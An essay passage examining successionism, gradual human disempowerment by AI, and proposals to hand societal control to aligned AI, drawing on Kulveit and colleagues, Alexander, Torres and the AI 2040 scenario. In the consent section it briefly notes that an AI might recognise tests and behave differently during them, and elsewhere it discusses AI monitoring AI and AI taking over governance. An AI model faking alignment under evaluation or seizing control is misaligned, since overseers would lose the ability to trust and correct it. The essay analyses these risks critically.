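Verdon's movement is based on his belief that the universe has a drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. He thinks the best thing people can do is help it by building advanced AI, even at humanity's expense. Moravec also argued from biology that we should welcome AI as the children of our minds. In a passage that Truthdig quotes, he wrote that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competing with one another.

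Biology offers little evidence of such a drive, since most living things have stayed simple. Even if the drive exists, people would have a duty to help it only if they ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards, and nobody believes that. Stars tend to burn out, for example, but nobody thinks we have a duty to speed this up. The philosopher David Hume noticed in 1740 that writers on morals often move from what *is* to what *ought to be* without explaining the step. Verdon does this when he moves from the universe's drive to a duty to help it.

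A successionist could repair the argument by saying that intelligence is good in itself, so a trend towards more of it is also good. That is a respectable position, but it doesn't depend on evolution. If intelligence is good, people have a reason to promote it whether or not the universe tends towards it. They would have even more reason if the universe tended towards less intelligence, because their help would make more difference.

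People who defend humanity can make the same mistake. Evolution gave people a strong wish to protect their children, but that does not prove they ought to. They ought to because children matter and need protection, and this would be just as true if the wish had come from somewhere else.

Samuel uses human evolution more carefully. She rejects the view that technology should only cure diseases and never enhance people, because humans have never been fixed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. She quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older idea "the naive version of humanism". This argument removes an objection to change but does not establish a duty to change. It also does not help the successionists much, because the people with the new jaws were descendants of the people with the old ones, not replacements for them.

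### Better or happier minds

The argument from moral superiority combines the claim that AIs could behave better than people with the separate claim that AIs could have better lives.

Behaving better than people would not give AIs a right to displace them, just as behaving better than a neighbour does not give someone a right to the neighbour's house. AIs might well behave better, since they could be more patient and more honest and would not need to eat animals. But being morally better normally includes not killing people or taking what they need, so an AI that pushed humanity aside would cast doubt on its own superiority. A truly worthy successor might therefore refuse to replace humanity. Successionists can answer that people could hand over the world voluntarily, but that would require the agreement of far more than a small group.

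The claim about happiness is harder to dismiss. Suppose the resources one person needs could support ten conscious AIs, each as happy as that person. Philosophers who hold the total view believe the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so they have a reason to prefer the ten AIs. Others hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. They would say that the person would lose everything by being replaced, but that not creating the AIs would deprive nobody. Philosophers were debating this long before AI and have not settled it.

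The total view has the same implication for humans. If a different population could live more happily on a country's land, then on this view it should replace the people who live there, provided that the gain outweighed the harm. Most people would call that a monstrous crime, however happy the newcomers were. Replacing everyone on Earth would be the same act on a larger scale, so someone who condemns replacing one country's people needs a special reason to accept replacing all of humanity.

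Faggella's image of the torch does not require AI to replace humanity either, since one torch can light another and go on burning. If consciousness is as precious as he says, that is a reason to create more conscious beings and keep the ones who already exist. It is also a reason for great caution, because nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious. If humanity handed the world over to machines that felt nothing, consciousness would die out, as George Eliot's narrator feared in 1879.

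Consciousness alone might not make an AI a worthy successor. A single enormous mind that counted grains of sand forever might be conscious, but few people would give up the human race for it. Many would want to know whether the successors were separate individuals who were curious, enjoyed things and cared about one another. Training on human writing, which reassured the researcher in New York, does not guarantee these traits.

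Vallor has criticised the word "superhuman" on similar grounds. She argues that people who use it compare humans with machines by the tasks each can perform, which leaves out most of what matters in being human, such as feeling and caring about things. Later AIs might have these qualities too, as successionists can reply, but a higher score on a mathematics test is no evidence that they do.

Samuel objects to judging from a cosmic point of view. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". This cannot mean that only what humans value counts, because then a cow's suffering would matter only if some human minded it. The claim that value is always value to someone would also help the successionists, since AIs would presumably be valuable to themselves. Her objection is stronger if it means that a loss is always a loss for someone. The happiness of AIs would be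 good for the AIs, but it would not make extinction any less bad for the people who died. A defender of the total view can accept this and still say that the gain is larger than the loss. Samuel could then reply that nobody in particular would be better off on balance.

### What the charge of speciesism proves

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a being's suffering matters equally, whatever its species, and that ignoring a pig's pain because it is a pig is a prejudice, much like ignoring a person's pain because of their race.

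The argument also applies to machines. If an AI could suffer, its pain would matter as much as the same amount of pain in a human, and "it's only a computer" would be a poor excuse for causing it. This does not depend on claims about evolution or the destiny of the universe, so it holds even when those claims fail. It counts against Moravec's plan to keep superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", and against creating conscious AIs and then treating them as equipment.

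The argument against speciesism does not show that AIs should replace us. Giving equal weight to the interests of humans and AIs means that human interests still count, and one of the strongest is the interest in staying alive. Singer's readers did not conclude that pigs should replace humans. Someone who opposes speciesism can object to wiping out gorillas so that humans can use their forests, and can object to wiping out humans for the benefit of AIs on the same grounds. By Musk's account, he had asked only that humans still exist in the future, which he could want without thinking that machines count for less.

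Deciding against building AIs that could replace us is not prejudiced either, because prejudice involves mistreating someone, and an AI that nobody builds has not been mistreated. Only someone who thinks people have a duty to create as many happy beings as possible can disagree, and that duty would also require most couples to have many more children than they want.

Musk also said that he favoured humans because he was on their team. People give special weight to those close to them. They don't usually call a mother a bigot for spending her savings on her own daughter's education when a stranger's daughter would benefit more. But racists have excused terrible things in the name of loyalty to their own kind, so loyalty needs limits. The mother may not steal the other girl's money to pay for her daughter's lessons. Loyalty to humanity could justify keeping the Earth as a home for people, but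 not torturing a conscious machine for fun.

The charge of speciesism is strongest when humans and AI cannot both get what they need. If a hospital had only enough electricity to keep either one patient or one conscious AI alive, and the AI had just as much to lose, then "the patient is human" would need further defence. In December, an interviewer asked Musk what entitles people to say that human consciousness is superior to advanced AI if they are not made in the image of God. Musk answered that there is a good chance that humans are made in the image of some creator. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) also reports that he said "To Optimus, we are the gods," referring to the humanoid robot that his company Tesla is developing. The comparison does not help his side, because if resembling one's maker gives a being special worth, then Optimus,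 which Tesla built in human form, has some of that worth too.

### Why the idea spreads

Some critics are more interested in why people find successionism attractive than in whether it is true. They treat its spread as a case of cultural evolution. Many of the people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster. They also want to think of themselves as good, and the thought that their work may kill everybody makes that uncomfortable. Successionism removes the discomfort by casting AI as humanity's rightful heir and its builders as heroes.

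The same belief can ease other worries. People who feel sad that machines may soon outdo them at everything can see this as part of a grand story, and people who grew up believing that technology makes life better can keep believing it. Chatbots may add to the effect, since users may grow attached to the ones that seem to have feelings, and some of these tell users about a coming partnership between humans and AI.

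This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that successionism is false, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. A man may believe that his rival's business is failing because he enjoys the thought, and still be right. People who fear that AI will destroy the world may also have a bad reason for their belief, since they may enjoy feeling that they understand something important that others have missed. If such motives made a belief false, both sides would be wrong, even though one of them may be right.

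AI researchers' acceptance of succession would be weaker evidence for the view if they needed to believe it to feel comfortable at work. Outsiders might take widespread acceptance among researchers as a sign that experts had discovered something, but it would be more impressive if the arguments persuaded people who had nothing to gain from them.

If the explanation is right, successionism should be more common the closer people are to building advanced AI. A survey of people in many occupations could partly test this. But the same pattern would also appear if people who already look forward to machine successors choose to work in AI. Moravec, for example, dreamed of intelligent machines long before anyone could feel guilty about building them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined an AI company.

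### Torres on replacement and coexistence

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) argues that the debate about successionism misses most of the people whose plans would replace humanity. Torres distinguishes successionists, who would build new minds that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island", from the many transhumanists who reject this. Transhumanists want to improve humans through technology, and these would prefer the successors to be transformed versions of themselves, with enhanced bodies or with minds uploaded to computers. Torres objects, as with Altman's merger, that this would still replace humanity.

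Torres divides the plan into two steps: creating or becoming a new posthuman species, and then replacing humanity with it. Those who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans. Torres considers this implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources that posthumans could spend on their own projects.

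One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that AI might make it possible to "radically modify human biology" and that uploading might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Even if these technologies did lead to human extinction, that would not show that Amodei favours it. Someone who supports a new motorway can expect it to cause a few fatal accidents without favouring them, and Amodei may not expect humanity to die out at all. Torres could fairly reply that the victims would not care what anyone had favoured. But then the argument is about whether these technologies would lead to extinction, and calling transhumanists "pro-extinctionists" does not help to settle it.

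Torres groups transhumanists with several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label shows that these movements share some hopes about a posthuman future, but it can hide their disagreements. In October 2026, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that scientists should have the time they need to make AI safe, but that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres, who quotes the letter, counts Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. The passage shows that Alexander wants superintelligence eventually, but not that he wants humanity to end.

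Defenders of coexistence can reply that Torres is wrong to suggest humans would have to be much of a burden to posthumans. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans who could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people. People also look after many beings that are of no economic use to them, including elderly cats.

Even if posthumans had to give up little to spare humans, those that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to do so. The argument from the size of the Sun also assumes that the posthumans have already moved into space. Until then, they would need land and electricity on Earth, which people need too. Coexistence would therefore depend on whether the most powerful posthumans cared about ordinary humans and could restrain any that did not. Even a large number of kind posthumans might not be enough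 to protect humans if one indifferent rival could take over the Earth while they were busy elsewhere.

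## Losing control without dying out, 2025 to 2026

Humans could survive alongside much more powerful beings and still have no say in the future, like the people in Bernal's human zoo. Since 2025, some writers have described how people might gradually end up in this position without anyone wanting it, and others have asked whether people should choose it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them. People deliberately influence these systems when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. But the systems have also always depended on human workers, soldiers and audiences, which has limited how badly they could treat people. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI took over the work, this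 influence would disappear, and deliberate influence would weaken too, because a union cannot win much by stopping work that a machine can do.

In this argument, people could lose influence even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, because every firm, government and household would have a good reason to give AI the next task. The argument therefore does not depend on selfish AIs, which Hendrycks expected competition to produce.

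For over a century, pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP, the value of everything the country produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can afford the coffee that farmers grow and baristas make mostly because they are paid for their own work. If firms replaced their workers with AI, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Competition would push firms to drop human oversight, as Hendrycks had also argued. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to acquire, so workers would be replaced sooner.

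People might get little warning from their wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. People might also stay rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities, much as Moravec had imagined in a completely free market.

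The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that destroyed everyone who believed it would disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another would remove that limit. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the early copying, because they found Sydney funny or alarming, so the case does not show that a culture can spread without people.

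States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants skilled workers has to educate them, and one that wants to suppress a crowd by force needs soldiers willing to shoot. AI could generate the tax revenue, do the paperwork and operate the weapons. It could also monitor the population closely enough to stop protests before they began.

### A government that can do without wages

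Suppose a country has 10 million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, and the government takes 30% of their pay, or $150 billion. It spends $5 billion a year on improving its schools, and wages would be 10% lower without that spending. Cutting it would save $5 billion but lose $15 billion in taxes, so even a government that cared only about its revenue would keep paying.

Now suppose AI does most of the work. Total wages fall by 90%, so the tax on them brings in only $15 billion, but taxes on AI companies and everything else bring in $485 billion. The government collects two and a half times as much as before. If it stopped improving the schools, it would save $5 billion and lose only $1.5 billion in taxes. A tax strike would also put less pressure on the government. If one worker in ten refused to pay, it would lose 0.3% of its revenue, compared with 7.5% before.

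The government could still pay for the schools, and more easily than before. It has lost only its selfish reason to. How much that matters depends on how well people can make governments behave decently for other reasons.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. These states tend to depend less on the public, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

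### Ownership, law and votes

People can have economic power without working. A retired couple can live on their savings, and shareholders who know little about a company can still receive its profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing, since some humans will by default keep their capital and earn a significant income from it. It concedes that these people will be a small fraction of humanity. Everyone else might be little better off if the owners of the machines, rather than the machines themselves, took their influence.

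Owners could also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's property grew in value by 5% a year in an economy that grew by 30%, the family would be 2.7 times as rich after twenty years, but its share of the economy would have fallen to about a seventieth of what it was. A fund that bought shares in every company would avoid this if new companies sold shares to the public and the courts upheld the fund's claims.

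The law protects weak people from strong ones, and it might similarly protect humans among far more capable machines. An elderly widow can keep her house from a gang of young men because the police would come. But her protection depends on police officers and judges who are human. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help write and interpret laws, and perhaps to decide cases, until people cannot understand the rules without its help. Laws that nobody understood could still protect people, just as brakes protect drivers who do not know how they work. But if those laws stopped protecting them, people might find it hard to discover why or to argue for better ones.

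Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, as Moravec expected. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would shift the burden of protecting people from the economy to the state. People would rely on payments from a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could spend some of their wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and AI would shape much of what voters read. People might use one of these systems to correct the failures of another, but all of them would be under pressure at once.

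That is a good reason to worry about elections, but not to conclude that they would stop working. Governments court pensioners, most of whom no longer have jobs, because they vote. People who lost their economic importance would still have votes, but a government would find it easier to ignore or cancel an election, and more tempting if it also had an army that never refused an order.

AI might help citizens as well as governments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. A loyal delegate could read every bill and tell its user who would gain from it. Millions of delegates could organise a boycott that started only when enough people had promised to join. But a boycott would not hurt companies that no longer needed those customers, and rich people could probably afford better delegates. Delegates would be most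 useful early, while ordinary people still had something to bargain with.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička (2026) complains that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe, with every change making the next one worse and nobody pushing back hard enough to reverse it. Jedlička expects people to fight over AI before it reaches its full power, because they will act on what they think is coming, and calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

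There are already signs of opposition. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. The survey does not show that they would give up AI, since some may use it every day and only want the data centre built elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues also expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that do not. Jedlička's objection makes a gradual loss of control less certain, but the danger remains, since a government that feared its rivals or its own citizens might automate its army sooner.

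Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing income from AI to support human work. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more tempting it is to evade. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz welcomed "a good paper" on the problem but knew of no good solution.

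### Handover as a choice

Gradual disempowerment would happen without anyone choosing it, but some people think humanity should deliberately give control to AI. Scott Alexander defends a version of this view in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates handover from successionism because supporters of handover put human interests first. They think aligned AIs, which reliably pursue what is good for people, might serve those interests best if they were in control.

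Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest very different amounts of power. A president can usually lose an election, and a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence and theft. Alexander seems to prefer "God", according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), in which people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

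Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction", which adapts nuclear deterrence to target computing power. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the post announcing the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). According to Torres, who opposes the plan, people then willingly hand all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs.

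Another danger in the scenario is what people would do with superintelligence. Even if a company aligned its AIs, the argument goes, a tiny group, or perhaps one person, might control the world's only army of them. An AI that cared about everyone could look like a safer ruler. But the scenario also gives a reason to doubt that these are the only choices. If governments could hold superintelligence back for ten years, they might be able to do so for longer, though a treaty that lasted ten years might not last a hundred.

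Teslo, a scientist and writer, had recently moved to San Francisco when she published her criticism on 11 November 2026. Someone building AI at a large company had told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. Parekh reports her estimate that some version of this view is held by 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies, and by a larger share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate does not come from a survey, and it seems to include people who are merely resigned to handing control to AI.

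She argues that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. Defenders can reply that friends and grandparents can be loved without being useful, and that many people enjoy retirement. That partly answers her concern about usefulness, but not her concern about democracy and consent. A retired person can still vote, whereas people under Alexander's "God" could not change the direction of their society unless the AI allowed it.

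On 25 November Dario Amodei rejected a report in Axios that linked him to such views. According to Castro, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

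The distinction between giving AI a task and handing over control is clear for a cancer drug but less so for a government. A finance ministry might let AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, then adjust spending every week because ministers are too slow. Each of these is a task, but together they make up a large part of governing. A country could hand over most of its decisions this way even if its leaders sincerely opposed giving up control.

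Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from what other leaders at Anthropic have said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public statements but thinks AI companies have no workable alternative to handover. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. The proposal would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that every plan for avoiding handover is at least as bad as handover itself, except not building superintelligence.

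### What consent would require

People who agreed to a handover would need to know what they were agreeing to. Alexander's condition is that we determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but the staff of one company could be satisfied long before anyone else had seen the evidence. The evidence might also mislead them if the AI had learned to recognise tests and behave differently during them.

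They would also need a real alternative. A man who gives his wallet to a mugger would rather lose the wallet than his life, but he has not consented to the robbery. If a company built a superintelligence and then told the public that handover was the only way to survive, it could hardly call the public's agreement free. If the danger came from someone else, handover would be more like a risky operation, which a patient can freely accept even though the only alternative is death.

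It is less clear who would have to agree. Nobody could expect all 8.3 billion people to agree, and democracies let majorities bind minorities on many questions. But someone who loses a vote on taxes can campaign to reverse it or move abroad. A world government run by AI would leave the losers nowhere to go, so a narrow majority seems insufficient. Future generations could not vote, but they would have to live with the decision whether people accepted AI rule or refused it.

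The hardest condition to meet is that people could change their minds. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. A defender of handover could propose a ten-year trial, after which control would return to people unless they voted to continue. But an AI that ran the power stations, the police and the army would have to be willing to give up control. People could force it to do so only if they could still run these things, or recover them, without its help.

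### How much work still needs people

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real digital freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short on about 59 of every 100 projects, and a client who could not tell which ones would need an expert to check the work. The index also excludes in-person work.

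The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

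The timing suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. The decline began in April 2023, and two and a half years later the best agent still failed at more than 97% of the freelance projects. Higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic could also have reduced recruitment. The size of the gap also depends on the trend the institutes chose for comparison. But AI could have reduced hiring without being able to do whole jobs. Chatbots could have helped existing staff do more, and companies may have hired less because they expected better AI soon, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. The gap alone does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

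Programming shows how a human role can shrink without disappearing. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how much work people did on each change. A change counts as needing a human whether a programmer spends two days writing it or two minutes correcting an AI's plan, but a company that relied on the second kind of help might employ far fewer programmers.

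Physical work is harder to judge, because the best results come from narrow tests. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind described a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. At that rate, a robot that attempted 1,000 such tasks a day would fail at 40, and someone would have to deal with the failures. Errors also add up over a long job. If the robot had the same success rate at each step of a 50-step job, it would finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

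In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models ten tasks to perform by controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This suggests that a model does not have to specialise in robotics to control a body, but a simulated robot does not wear out or need spare parts.

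In 1863 Butler wrote that machines would still need people to supply their fuel, repair them and build new ones. None of these results shows that this has changed. The robot in the car factory did not mine the metal for its body, make its chips or run the power station that charged it. To do without people, machines would have to do every job in that chain, including rare ones such as repairing a power line after a storm. An average score can be high even when machines lack a skill that the whole chain depends on.

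But most people could lose their influence long before machines stopped needing any human help. If a state needed 50,000 technicians to keep its machines running, it would have to keep those technicians content, but not the other 50 million citizens. To find out whether people are losing their bargaining power, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and tracking how many major company decisions AI makes.
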